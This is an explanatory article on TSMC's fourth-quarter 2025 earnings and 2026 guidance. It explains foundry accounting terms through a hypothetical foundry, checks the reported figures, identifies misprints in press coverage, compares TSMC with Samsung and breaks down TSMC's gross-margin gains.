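# TSMC's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings: the results, the 2026 forecasts and how to judge them

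## What TSMC makes and how it reports its earnings

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. It makes most of the advanced chips that run AI systems, along with the main processors of many smartphones and PCs. It publishes its sales, costs and profit every three months. On 15 January 2026 it reported a record net profit of NT$505.7 billion (about US$16.3 billion) for the fourth quarter of 2025 and issued forecasts for 2026. Most designers of AI chips depend on TSMC's factories, so many people outside finance use its results to gauge demand for AI. To do that, they need to know something about the business and understand about a dozen accounting terms.

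### Foundries, customers and nodes

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. TSMC has done only this since it opened in 1987. TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that it has never designed or sold a chip under its own name, so customers can hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Customers don't need their own factories, and TSMC can fill its factories with orders from many companies. In 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers.

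TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC had 69.9% of foundry sales in 2025, with Samsung a distant second. TSMC puts its own share at 40% because its definition of the market also includes packaging, testing and the factories of companies that make their own chips, except memory.

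In its annual accounts, TSMC identifies customers that bring in at least a tenth of its revenue only by letter. In 2025 Customer A accounted for 19%, up from 12% the year before, and Customer B for 17%, down from 22%. The press infers, fairly safely, that A is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and B is Apple. A Taiwan News report, which user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum, bases the inference on a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had become TSMC's top customer. *Chip manufacturing*, from the German news site heise online, also lists Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek as presumably large customers for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips, and AMD, which designs server processors and AI chips, as a major customer for the 2-nanometre ones.

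Those nanometre figures refer to nodes, or generations of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes are N7, N5, N3 and N2. A smaller number means a newer process, whose chips can run faster or use less power. The number was once a physical measurement but is now little more than a name. TSMC calls its 7-nanometre and newer processes "advanced technologies". In the fourth quarter of 2025 these brought in 77% of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once. Old nodes stay in use for years, and the 28-nanometre process still contributed 6%.

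TSMC also breaks down its sales by what the chips are used for. The largest category is high-performance computing, or HPC. It includes AI accelerators (chips built to train or run AI models in data centres), PC and server processors, consumer graphics chips and networking chips. A rise in HPC sales can therefore come from products that have little to do with AI.

New nodes require new machines and usually new buildings. TSMC spent US$40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity. The chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC therefore has to commit the money well before it knows what it will sell. Customers take on a little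 of the risk by paying in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC held NT$189.9 billion of these payments at the end of 2025, down from NT$291.1 billion a year earlier.

### From sales to profit

Suppose a small foundry called Harbour Chips sets aside US$500 million this year for machines. That sum is its capital budget, and the amount it actually spends on them is its capital expenditure, or capex. The machines can process 100,000 wafers a year, and the share of that capacity in use is Harbour's utilisation. Harbour sells each finished wafer for US$5,000. The table shows its finances for one year, first with the factory full and then with half as many orders.

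| US$ million, unless marked | Full factory | Half-full factory |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold (number) | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Revenue | 500 | 250 |
| Depreciation | 100 | 100 |
| Other production costs | 100 | 50 |
| Gross profit | 300 | 100 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 40% |
| Research, sales and administration | 50 | 50 |
| Operating profit | 250 | 50 |
| Operating margin | 50% | 20% |
| Tax at 20% | 50 | 10 |
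| Net profit | 200 | 40 |

Revenue is the value of the goods delivered in the period. TSMC records it when the customer takes control of the chips, generally on delivery, so a payment to reserve capacity is not yet revenue.

The next item is the cost of making the goods, and at a foundry the largest part of this is often depreciation. Harbour paid US$500 million for its machines all at once but expects to use them for five years, so its accountants charge US$100 million to each year. TSMC does the same, spreading the cost of machinery over five years and the cost of buildings over ten to twenty. It starts depreciating a machine only when the machine is ready for use. Heavy spending in one year can therefore reduce profit for several years. In 2025 depreciation was NT$638.0 billion, about 42% of TSMC's NT$1,527.8 billion in production costs.

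Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of making the goods, as a share of revenue. Operating profit is what remains after also subtracting research, sales and administrative costs, and operating margin is that profit as a share of revenue. TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion on research in 2025, by far the largest of these extra costs.

Net profit is what remains after all costs and tax. Harbour has no debts or savings, so its net profit is its operating profit minus tax. TSMC's net profit also includes interest on its large cash holdings, which came to NT$105.7 billion in 2025. Its headline net profit is only the part that belongs to TSMC's own shareholders, because outside partners own parts of some subsidiaries, such as its factory companies in Japan and Germany. For 2025 the outside owners' combined share was a loss of NT$2.5 billion, so the shareholders' part was slightly larger than the total.

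Earnings per share is net profit divided by the number of shares. If Harbour has 100 million shares, it earns US$2 per share. Foreign companies' shares often trade in New York through American depositary receipts, or ADRs, and one TSMC ADR represents five TSMC shares. TSMC's fourth-quarter earnings of NT$19.50 per share therefore equal NT$97.50 per ADR, or US$3.14 at the quarter's average exchange rate.

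The right-hand column of the table shows why a foundry cares so much about keeping its factories full. When Harbour loses half its orders, its profit falls by four-fifths, because the machines cost the same whether they run or stand idle. Conversely, a foundry whose factories fill up can report profit growing much faster than sales, even if it hasn't raised prices.

### Currencies, comparisons and forecasts

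TSMC keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars (NT$) but makes almost all its sales in US dollars. It forecasts revenue in US dollars because a forecast in New Taiwan dollars would also depend on the exchange rate. Its margins still depend on that rate because it pays many of its costs in New Taiwan dollars, so it states the rate it has assumed. For the first quarter of 2026, this was NT$31.6 to the US dollar.

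Growth can also be measured against either the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier. The first comparison shows recent change but mixes the trend with seasonal effects, such as phone makers stocking up for a launch. The second removes most of the seasonal effect but includes changes that may be nine months old. TSMC's sales in December 2025 fell 2.5% from November but rose 20.4% from December 2024. Focus Taiwan attributed the monthly fall to the slow season, which TSMC had forecast.

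TSMC's quarterly management report gives four correct growth rates for fourth-quarter revenue, comparing it with the previous quarter and the year-earlier quarter in both US dollars and New Taiwan dollars. Revenue rose 1.9% from the third quarter in US dollars and 5.7% in New Taiwan dollars. The New Taiwan dollar figure was higher because the average value of the US dollar rose from NT$29.91 to NT$31.01. Compared with a year earlier, when the US dollar averaged NT$32.30, revenue rose 25.5% in US dollars and 20.5% in New Taiwan dollars. Readers need to know the currency and comparison period to interpret a single growth rate in a headline.

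Changes in margins are measured in percentage points. TSMC's gross margin, for example, rose 2.8 points, from 59.5% in the third quarter to 62.3% in the fourth.

Companies often describe growth over several years with the compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would take the first value to the last. If Harbour's revenue grows from US$500 million to US$605 million in two years, its CAGR is 10%, even if all the growth came in the second year.

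A company's published forecast of its own results is called its guidance. TSMC usually gives a range, and commentators tend to quote the midpoint. Analysts at banks and research firms also make forecasts, and an average of these is called the consensus. There is no official consensus, and each firm that compiles one chooses which analysts to include, so a company can beat one average by more than another.

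### What TSMC publishes, and when

Before its quarterly results, TSMC publishes monthly revenue figures, each around the tenth of the following month. The 10 December notice, carried in insideHPC's *TSMC November Revenue up 25% YoY* (2025), put November revenue at NT$343.6 billion. On 9 January, TSMC (2026) reported NT$335.0 billion for December and NT$3,809.05 billion for all of 2025. Fourth-quarter revenue could then be calculated, and it was the first quarterly total above NT$1 trillion. The monthly notices do not include costs, profit or a breakdown by product.

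TSMC reported its fourth-quarter results on 15 January 2026. In its press release, TSMC (2026) gave its profit, margins and the revenue shares of its advanced nodes, along with first-quarter guidance and the capital budget for 2026. The quarterly management report, published the same day, added sales by category and region, the number of wafers shipped, cash flow, capital spending by quarter and average exchange rates. The analyst call began at 14:00 Taipei time. Only the call covered TSMC's forecast of revenue growth for the whole of 2026, the share of revenue that came from AI accelerators and the company's growth targets to 2029. Analysts also asked questions, and the published transcript marks several places where TSMC later corrected or completed an answer.

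The January figures were still provisional. According to a footnote to the results table in the press release, the board had not yet approved them. It did so on 10 February, when it authorised the audited annual accounts. The totals contained little new by then, but the notes to the accounts added details such as the amount of depreciation within production costs and the revenue from Customers A and B. *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, in the newsletter Culpium, reports that Huang declined to discuss the ranking of customers when the newsletter asked him about it on 15 January.

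Also on 10 February, TSMC (2026) reported January sales of NT$401.3 billion, the first figure to compare with the new guidance. The last document on 2025 was the annual report, which TSMC (2026) filed with the US stock market regulator on 16 April.

The main figures of 15 January were these:

| | Figure | On the previous quarter | On the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Results, fourth quarter of 2025** | | | |
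| Revenue in NT$ | NT$1,046.09 billion | +5.7% | +20.5% |
| Revenue in US$ | US$33.73 billion | +1.9% | +25.5% |
| Gross margin | 62.3% | +2.8 points | +3.3 points |
| Operating margin | 54.0% | +3.4 points | +5.0 points |
| Net profit | NT$505.74 billion | +11.8% | +35.0% |
| Earnings per share | NT$19.50 | +11.8% | +35.0% |
| **Guidance** | | | |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | US$34.6–35.8 billion | +4% (midpoint) | +38% (midpoint) |
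| Gross margin, first quarter of 2026 | 63–65% | | |
| Operating margin, first quarter of 2026 | 54–56% | | |
| Revenue growth in US$, 2026 | | | close to 30% |
| Capital budget, 2026 | US$52–56 billion | | |

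## Checking the fourth-quarter figures and the record

Most of the January figures depend on one another, so readers can check them with a calculator. The table uses figures from TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet*, which also includes the income statement (the steps from revenue to net profit). A few sums differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| NT$ billion | Q4 2025 | Q4 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
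| Revenue | 1,046.1 | 868.5 | +20.5% |
| Cost of making the goods | 394.1 | 356.1 | +10.7% |
| **Gross profit** | 652.0 | 512.4 | +27.2% |
| Research, sales and administration | 88.2 | 86.3 | +2.1% |
| Other operating items | +1.1 | −0.3 | |
| **Operating profit** | 564.9 | 425.7 | +32.7% |
| Interest and other non-operating income | 27.5 | 23.1 | +19.0% |
| **Pre-tax profit** | 592.4 | 448.8 | +32.0% |
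| Tax | 86.9 | 74.3 | +17.0% |
| Profit including outside owners' share | 505.4 | 374.5 | +35.0% |
| Outside owners' share | −0.3 | −0.2 | |
| **Net profit** | 505.7 | 374.7 | +35.0% |

TSMC kept NT$54.00 of every NT$100 of revenue as operating profit. It earned another NT$2.60 in other income, mostly interest on its cash, and paid NT$8.30 in tax, leaving a net profit of NT$48.30.

The last column explains most of the profit growth. Revenue rose by NT$177.6 billion from a year earlier, while production costs rose by only NT$38.0 billion, mainly because factories were fuller and TSMC cut costs. Operating expenses hardly changed, because a NT$5.8 billion fall in sales and administration spending offset most of a NT$7.6 billion rise in research spending. Operating profit therefore rose by NT$139.2 billion, or 78% of the extra revenue.

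### The effect of tax

Net profit rose 35.0%, more than the 32.0% rise in pre-tax profit, because TSMC's tax rate fell. In its management report, TSMC reported an effective tax rate (tax as a share of pre-tax profit) of 14.7% for the fourth quarter of 2025, down from 16.6% a year earlier. It therefore kept 85.3% of its pre-tax profit, up from 83.4%, which added about 2.3% to net profit. Combining this with the rise in pre-tax profit gives the 35.0% increase (1.320 × 1.023 ≈ 1.350).

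At the year-earlier tax rate, net profit would have been about NT$494.6 billion, still a record. About NT$11 billion of the NT$131 billion increase came from the lower rate. The 32.7% rise in operating profit is therefore a better measure of the business than the 35.0% rise in net profit in the headlines.

A low tax rate in one quarter is not unusual. TSMC's rate was 16.0% for 2025 as a whole, and subtracting the last two quarters from the annual totals gives 17.9% for the first half. The third-quarter rate was 14.0%, lower than the fourth quarter's, so net profit rose less than pre-tax profit between the two quarters, by 11.8% compared with 12.8%. On TSMC's January call, Wendell Huang said he expected a rate of 17–18% in 2026. At 17.5%, the midpoint of that range, fourth-quarter net profit would have been about NT$489 billion.

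### Misprints and mismatched units

The same arithmetic reveals a mistake in the press release of 15 January. In its results table, TSMC listed operating profit for the fourth quarter of 2024 as NT$452,713 million and growth as 32.7%, but growth from that base to NT$564,903 million would be only 24.8%. The correct figure, with the 2 and the 5 swapped, is NT$425,713 million, which yields 32.7%. It appears in the accounts and in TSMC (2025), where the company first reported that quarter.

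A reader could have caught this error from the release alone. The next row of the table gives pre-tax profit for the same quarter as NT$448,798 million. An operating profit of NT$452,713 million would mean that TSMC had a non-operating loss, although it earns billions in interest every quarter. Bookkeepers also check for swapped digits by testing whether the difference between the wrong number and the right one is a multiple of nine, as it always is after a swap. Here the difference is 27,000. The error doesn't affect any 2025 figure, but anyone who copied it into a spreadsheet would get an operating margin of 52.1% for the fourth quarter of 2024 instead of 49.0%, and would miss more than half of the improvement since.

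The second misprint is larger. Chen and Hsiao, in *TSMC's 4Q25 revenue surges 20.5% on advanced process demand*, an article on the trade news site DIGITIMES, gave fourth-quarter revenue as NT$1.4609 trillion, or US$46.21 billion. The correct figure is NT$1.04609 trillion; the article dropped a zero. The dollar amount is not independent confirmation, because it is just the wrong number divided by an exchange rate of about 31.6. The previous year's revenue is a better check. A rise from NT$868.5 billion to NT$1,460.9 billion would be 68%, not the 20.5% in the article's headline.

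Some reports also get the units wrong. Fahrutdinov, writing for the investment news site Oninvest, printed two forecasts of TSMC's quarterly profit as $478.4 billion and $467 billion, without the "NT" that marks New Taiwan dollars. They can't be US dollars, because TSMC's sales for the whole of 2025 were US$122.4 billion. AP's *TSMC* (2026), a short report that software generated from the results, gives a profit of US$3.14 "per share", which is actually the profit per ADR. The profit per ordinary share was US$0.63.

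Two reports can also give different profits in US dollars without either being wrong, if they use different exchange rates. AP puts TSMC's net profit at US$16.31 billion, while Reuters' *TSMC fourth-quarter profit leaps to record driven by AI boom* (2026) gives US$16 billion. AP's figure matches TSMC's own conversion at the quarter's average rate of NT$31.01 to the US dollar. Reuters used a rate of NT$31.59.

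### Whether the profit was a record

The previous high was NT$452.3 billion, in the third quarter of 2025, according to *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits* (Qin, 2026, Dow Jones Newswires). The fourth quarter exceeded it by NT$53.4 billion, or 11.8%.

Net profit also rose in US dollars, but by less, because the New Taiwan dollar weakened between the two quarters. At each quarter's average exchange rate, profit rose about 8%, from US$15.1 billion to US$16.3 billion.

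The net profit TSMC reported in January, NT$505.7 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, was indeed a record, but it was the third in a row. Profit fell from NT$374.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to NT$361.6 billion in the next quarter, then rose to NT$398.3 billion and NT$452.3 billion in the two quarters after that. TSMC has set a new record in every quarter since January's report, most recently NT$763.1 billion, which 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* for the Korean news site inews24.

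A company can also set records while its growth slows. TSMC's net profit grew 57.0% year on year in the fourth quarter of 2024. It grew 39.1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025), and 35.0% in the fourth.

The press counted the run of growth in two ways. Reuters called the result the seventh straight quarter of double-digit growth. TrendForce's *TSMC 2025 Q4 Net Profit Soars 35% YoY to Record NT$505.7B* (2026), citing an earlier Reuters report, said an eighth straight quarter of growth was expected. The two counts are compatible, and both compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. TSMC (2024) reported a 19.3% fall in net profit for the fourth quarter of 2023, so a run of growth could start no earlier than the first quarter of 2024, which allows eight quarters by the end of 2025. If only seven of those had double-digit growth, growth in the first must have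 been below 10%.

The run is much shorter when each quarter is compared with the one before it. Net profit fell 3.5% in the first quarter of 2025, then rose in each of the next three quarters.

### How far the profit beat the forecasts

Almost every news report said that TSMC had beaten expectations, but they were using different forecasts. At least four averages were in circulation:

| Compiled by | Forecast | TSMC's result was higher by |
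|---|---|---|
| LSEG | NT$478.4 billion | 5.7% |
| Bloomberg | NT$466.69 billion | 8.4% |
| FactSet | NT$465.83 billion | 8.6% |
| Zacks | US$2.82 per ADR | 11.3% |

Reuters used the LSEG figure, and Qin used the FactSet one. Daily Sabah's *TSMC's net profits jump 35% in Q4, beating expectations* gives the Bloomberg figure, which other reports rounded to NT$467 billion. AP supplied the Zacks figure.

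LSEG's estimate is the highest of the three in New Taiwan dollars, partly because its SmartEstimate, drawn here from 20 analysts, gives more weight to those whose forecasts have been more consistently accurate. The Bloomberg figure is an ordinary average. The analysts with better records had evidently expected more profit than the rest, so the gap between result and forecast is smallest for LSEG. LSEG's estimate is probably the fairest single benchmark, although none of these reports lists the individual forecasts behind it.

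The Zacks average comes from only five analysts. It was below the US$2.92 per ADR that TSMC had earned in the third quarter, which suggests that some of the forecasts were old or very cautious. An estimate in US dollars also includes a guess about the exchange rate. TSMC's 11% beat of the Zacks average means less than its 6% beat of LSEG's estimate, which came from 20 analysts.

Hardly any of the surprise on 15 January concerned sales, because TSMC's monthly figures had made the quarter's revenue public on 9 January. Daily Sabah reported that revenue had also beaten expectations, and TrendForce says the 9 January figures had surprised the market. Qin wrote that revenue met TSMC's guidance, but at US$33.73 billion it was 1% above the top of the US$32.2–33.4 billion range.

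By the 15th, analysts knew TSMC's revenue for the quarter and had to estimate the rest of the income statement. In October TSMC had forecast an operating margin of 49–51% for the quarter. Applying the midpoint of that range to the known revenue gives an operating profit of NT$523 billion. Adding the third quarter's non-operating income of NT$24.7 billion and subtracting 15% for tax leaves about NT$466 billion, almost exactly the FactSet and Bloomberg averages. The analysts' forecasts therefore look much like net profit calculated from TSMC's own guidance, though the match doesn't prove that they worked this way.

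The operating margin was 54.0%, three points above the top of the guided range. On revenue of NT$1,046 billion, three points are worth about NT$31 billion before tax and NT$27 billion after tax, which is also the amount by which TSMC beat the LSEG estimate.

Less than half of those three points came from the factories. Gross margin was 1.3 points above the top of its 59–61% range, and Huang told analysts this was mainly because TSMC had saved more on costs than it expected. Most of the rest came from research, sales and administration, on which TSMC spent 8.4% of revenue. Its two forecast ranges imply that it had planned to spend about 10%. Much of the gap between forecast and result therefore came from costs that were lower than planned. News reports tied the better-than-expected profit to demand for AI chips, which does explain why the factories were full.

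### TSMC and Samsung

South Korea's Samsung Electronics, the second-largest foundry, also had a record quarter at the end of 2025. When TSMC reported its results, Samsung had published only a preliminary operating profit of 20 trillion won, or US$13.8 billion according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Electronics hits record 20 trillion won operating profit in fourth quarter* (2026). The final figure was 20.07 trillion won, or US$13.9 billion according to IANS's *Samsung posts record operating profit in Q4 amid AI boom*.

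A fair comparison of TSMC's profit with Samsung's needs the same line of the income statement in the same currency. TSMC's operating profit for the quarter was US$18.2 billion, about 31% more than Samsung's. The gap in net profit was smaller, as TSMC made US$16.3 billion and Samsung roughly US$13.6 billion. TSMC's sales were about half of Samsung's, which were 93.8 trillion won, or some US$65 billion.

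Samsung, however, is a very different business. In its results for the quarter, Samsung (2026) attributed 16.4 trillion won of the operating profit to its chip division. Display panels earned 2.0 trillion, phones and network equipment 1.9 trillion, and the car-electronics and audio subsidiary Harman 0.3 trillion, while televisions and appliances lost 0.6 trillion. Most of the chip division's money came from memory chips, which store data for processors to work on. The foundry unit, the part that resembles TSMC, was losing money. TrendForce cites an estimate in the Korean newspaper Hankyung that Samsung's foundry and chip-design units together lost roughly 800 billion won.

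Memory profits behave differently from foundry profits because memory chips are largely standardised, while a foundry's customers can't easily take their designs elsewhere. Several companies make near-equivalent memory chips, and prices rise steeply when supply is short and fall when there is too much.

Suppose Harbour Chips, the imaginary foundry with US$500 million of revenue and US$250 million of operating profit when full, made memory instead. If the market price rose by a fifth, its costs would stay the same, so the extra US$100 million of revenue would all be profit, and operating profit would rise by 40%. If the price halved, the profit would disappear even though the factory was still full.

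Samsung's quarter resembles the first case. Its revenue rose 23.8% from a year earlier, but its operating profit more than tripled, from 6.49 trillion won to 20.07 trillion. Samsung credited a market-wide surge in memory prices, along with sales of more expensive products such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI accelerators use. The Standard's *Samsung sees strong AI demand after profit triples to record high* put the rise in chip profit at 470%. The higher prices hurt Samsung's phone business, which has to buy memory, and mobile profit fell by 10%. TSMC's revenue rose nearly as fast as Samsung's, but its operating profit rose by a third, and Huang described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic".

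TSMC's lead over Samsung lasted one more quarter at most. It was gone by the time both companies reported for the first quarter of 2026:

| US$ billion | Samsung's operating profit | TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 13.9 | 33.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 62 | 40.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 80.4 | 46.7 |

Samsung's operating profit for the first quarter comes from Nam's *Samsung Electronics posts $38.55 bil. in Q1 operating profit* (2026). It was more than TSMC's sales for the quarter. TSMC (2026) reported an operating profit of NT$659.0 billion, or about US$20.9 billion. Samsung's second-quarter figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the third from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). By the third quarter, Samsung's operating profit was nearly three times TSMC's, which was about US$27.4 billion. Chips accounted for 106.5 trillion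 won of Samsung's 107.4 trillion won operating profit.

Rising prices account for much of this. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다*, reported that the average price of one standard PC memory chip doubled from US$13 in March 2026 to US$26 in September. Falling prices could undo the gains, and investors know it. Fortune reported that shares in Samsung and its rival SK Hynix fell sharply in the week of their record second-quarter results, on worries about the cost of new factories and competition from China. Samsung is trying to make its income steadier and, according to 권, plans to commit 60–70% of its memory capacity to long-term contracts.

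Samsung did not overtake TSMC by winning its customers. 권 cites estimates that Samsung's foundry and chip-design units together were still losing about 1 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of the cost of preparing a new factory in Taylor, Texas.

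## Finding what raised the profit margin

TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 62.3% in the fourth. At fourth-quarter revenue, each percentage point is worth about NT$10.5 billion, so the 2.8-point rise added about NT$29 billion to profit before tax. On the January call, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, gave three reasons, in this order: cost improvement, a more favourable exchange rate, and higher utilisation. He didn't say how much each contributed.

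The three reasons come from a list of six factors that TSMC uses to explain its profitability. Huang gave the whole list in TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) and added that the exchange rate is not in the company's control. TSMC publishes far more about some of the factors than about others:

| Factor | What TSMC publishes about it |
|---|---|
| Developing new technology and starting it up | Research spending and start dates, but no profit by node |
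| Pricing | No prices |
| Utilisation | Annual capacity as a range, such as 17–18 million wafers |
| Cost reduction | Total production costs, but not the savings |
| Technology mix | Each node's share of wafer revenue, but not its number of wafers |
| Exchange rate | The average rate for every quarter |

The exchange-rate effect is the only one an outsider can calculate with any accuracy, so it makes sense to calculate it first and see how much of the rise in margin is left to explain.

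### The exchange rate

The US dollar rose 3.7% against the New Taiwan dollar between the third and fourth quarters, which is why TSMC's revenue grew 1.9% in US dollars but 5.7% in New Taiwan dollars (1.019 × 1.037 ≈ 1.057). Most of TSMC's costs are in New Taiwan dollars and did not rise with the exchange rate, so the profit margin rose too.

This estimate of the exchange rate's effect on the margin assumes that all sales are in US dollars and all production costs are in New Taiwan dollars. In the third quarter, TSMC spent NT$40.5 on production for every NT$100 of revenue. At the fourth quarter's exchange rate, the same chips would have brought in NT$103.7 and still cost NT$40.5 to make. Costs would have fallen from 40.5% of revenue to 39.1%, raising the margin by 1.4 points, half of the total rise.

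TSMC's rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. On the July 2025 call, Huang said that a 1% move in the exchange rate changes gross margin by about 0.4 points, so a 3.7% move changes it by 1.5 points. But he said that only about 75% of production costs are in New Taiwan dollars. If the other 25% are in US dollars, those costs rise along with revenue, and the gain shrinks to 1.1 points.

The rule and the 75% share are consistent only at a gross margin of about 47%, which is below today's, so the rule may date from a time when TSMC was less profitable. TSMC's annual reports also suggest a smaller effect. In the 2024 report, TSMC wrote that a 1% move in the exchange rate changed its operating margin by about 0.4 points, and it lowered the figure to 0.3 in the 2025 report. As margins rise, costs become smaller relative to revenue, so the exchange rate matters less. Currency therefore probably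 accounted for about two-fifths of the fourth-quarter rise, or closer to 1.1 points than to 1.5.

Currency also distorts the comparison with earlier quarters. In the second and third quarters of 2025 the New Taiwan dollar was getting stronger, which pushed the margin down. The third-quarter margin still rose 0.9 points, according to the transcript of the October call in Fintool's *Taiwan Semiconductor* (2025). The table applies TSMC's 0.4-point rule to all three quarters:

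| | Average NT$ per US$ | Reported change in gross margin | Currency effect | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 31.05 (from 32.88) | −0.2 points | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 29.91 | +0.9 points | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 31.01 | +2.8 points | +1.5 | +1.3 |

If 75% of costs are in New Taiwan dollars, the last column becomes +1.6, +2.1 and +1.7. The reported gain was three times as large in the fourth quarter as in the third, but the underlying gain was smaller by either method.

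The exchange rate had the opposite effect on the comparison with a year earlier. The US dollar fell from an average of NT$32.30 in the fourth quarter of 2024 to NT$31.01, which lowered the gross margin by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The margin still rose 3.3 points, so everything else must have added 4.6 to 5.0 points.

The same calculation works for the gap between the result and TSMC's forecast. In October TSMC had forecast a gross margin with a midpoint of 60%, assuming NT$30.6 to the US dollar. The actual rate of NT$31.01 was 1.3% more favourable, which added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to the margin. The margin was 2.3 points above the midpoint, so currency explains only about a fifth of the difference. That fits Huang's explanation that cost savings mattered most.

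In the third quarter, by contrast, the margin ended two points above the top of the forecast range, and Huang gave the exchange rate as the main reason, according to Fintool's transcript. TSMC had assumed NT$29 to the US dollar and got NT$29.91, which added roughly 0.9 to 1.3 points to the margin. Huang also expected the exchange rate to be the main support for the fourth-quarter margin. He forecast a rise of only half a point, with US-dollar revenue down 1%, and didn't mention new savings or fuller factories.

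### What is left after currency

Apart from the exchange rate, two things changed between the quarters. Revenue in US dollars rose 1.9%, and production costs fell 1.8%, from NT$401.4 billion to NT$394.1 billion. The table divides the margin gain between them, first on the assumption that all costs are in New Taiwan dollars and then with TSMC's 75%:

| Points of gross margin | All costs in NT$ | 75% of costs in NT$ |
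|---|---|---|
| Weaker New Taiwan dollar | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Higher revenue in US dollars | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lower production costs | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **2.8** |

The savings are larger in the right-hand column because the weaker New Taiwan dollar would have added about NT$3.7 billion to the costs that TSMC pays in US dollars. TSMC had to offset that increase before its total costs could fall.

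The last two rows don't match Huang's "utilisation" and "cost improvement", because fuller factories affect both rows by increasing revenue and lowering the cost of each wafer. The average production cost per wafer still rose 1.3% from the third quarter, to about NT$99,500, and TSMC shipped 3.0% fewer wafers. The average wafer was more advanced and sold for more.

### Fewer wafers, more revenue

Revenue per wafer is TSMC's revenue divided by the number of wafers it shipped. Both figures appear in its quarterly management report. TSMC counts smaller wafers as fractions of a standard 12-inch wafer.

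| | Wafers shipped (thousands) | Revenue (US$ billion) | Revenue per wafer (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 3,418 | 26.88 | 7,860 |
| Q3 2025 | 4,085 | 33.10 | 8,100 |
| Q4 2025 | 3,961 | 33.73 | 8,520 |
| Full year 2024 | 12,910 | 90.08 | 6,980 |
| Full year 2025 | 15,022 | 122.42 | 8,150 |

Revenue per wafer rose 5% from the third quarter to the fourth and 17% for the full year. Most of the annual increase had happened by the fourth quarter of 2024, when revenue per wafer was already US$7,860. It rose only 8% over the following year.

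TSMC's revenue per wafer can rise without any change in prices if it sells a larger share of expensive wafers. Suppose Harbour Chips sells 50,000 older wafers at US$3,000 and 50,000 newer ones at US$7,000, for an average of US$5,000. If it sells 40,000 older and 60,000 newer wafers the next year, the average rises 8% to US$5,400, although neither price has changed. TSMC's mix also shifted toward newer wafers. Its most advanced large-volume node, N3, rose from 23% of wafer revenue in the third quarter to 28% in the fourth, and from 18% in 2024 to 24% in 2025.

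Revenue per wafer also includes packaging, which is the work of mounting and connecting finished chips, for example to join an AI processor to its memory. Packaging adds revenue without adding wafers. Huang said on the January call that advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, up from about 8% in 2024. Excluding advanced packaging, revenue per wafer rose 14%, from roughly US$6,400 to US$7,300, compared with 17% when it is included.

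The shift towards N3 in the fourth quarter raised revenue per wafer but held back the margin. N3 wafers sell for more, but they also cost more to make, and N3's gross margin was still below the company average in January. Huang expected it to catch up during 2026. N3's lower margin may be why he left technology mix out of his three reasons.

### Fuller factories and older machines

TSMC doesn't publish its utilisation rate, but its 2025 annual report allows a rough estimate. TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025 from factories able to make 17–18 million, so it used about 83–88% of its capacity. In 2024 it shipped 12.9 million and could make 16–17 million, so it used about 76–81%. Shipments rose by 2.1 million wafers and capacity by only about 0.5 million. Even if all the new capacity was used, about three-quarters of the extra wafers came from capacity TSMC already had.

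This method doesn't work for a single quarter, so outsiders have to rely on Huang's statement that utilisation rose in the fourth quarter. Shipments fell that quarter, but utilisation can rise while shipments fall because advanced wafers need more processing steps and machine time. Wafers that enter production in one quarter may also ship in the next. And TSMC is reducing its capacity for small, older wafers, as its chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed on the call.

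The benefit of fuller factories is clearest in depreciation, which TSMC reports together with amortisation, the equivalent for assets like software and patents. The two totalled NT$170.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 and NT$162.1 billion a year later, according to the accounts TSMC published in January. Revenue grew 20.5% over the same period, so their share of revenue fell from 19.6% to 15.5%.

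That 4.1-point fall is larger than the 3.3-point rise in gross margin. The comparison isn't exact, because about 7% of depreciation and amortisation belongs to research and administration rather than production. Even so, lower depreciation relative to revenue accounts for all of the year's gain in gross margin, while other production costs rose slightly as a share of revenue. From the third quarter to the fourth, depreciation and amortisation fell by 0.9 points as a share of revenue, but more than half of that fall came from the exchange rate, which raised revenue in New Taiwan dollars.

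Depreciation fell even though TSMC was spending heavily on new factories and equipment, partly because machines often outlast their five years of depreciation. In the sixth year, Harbour's annual charge of US$100 million drops to zero. If Harbour sells the same 100,000 wafers at the same price, its gross margin rises from 60% to 80%. TSMC began volume production on N5 in 2020, so its first N5 machines reached this point in 2025.

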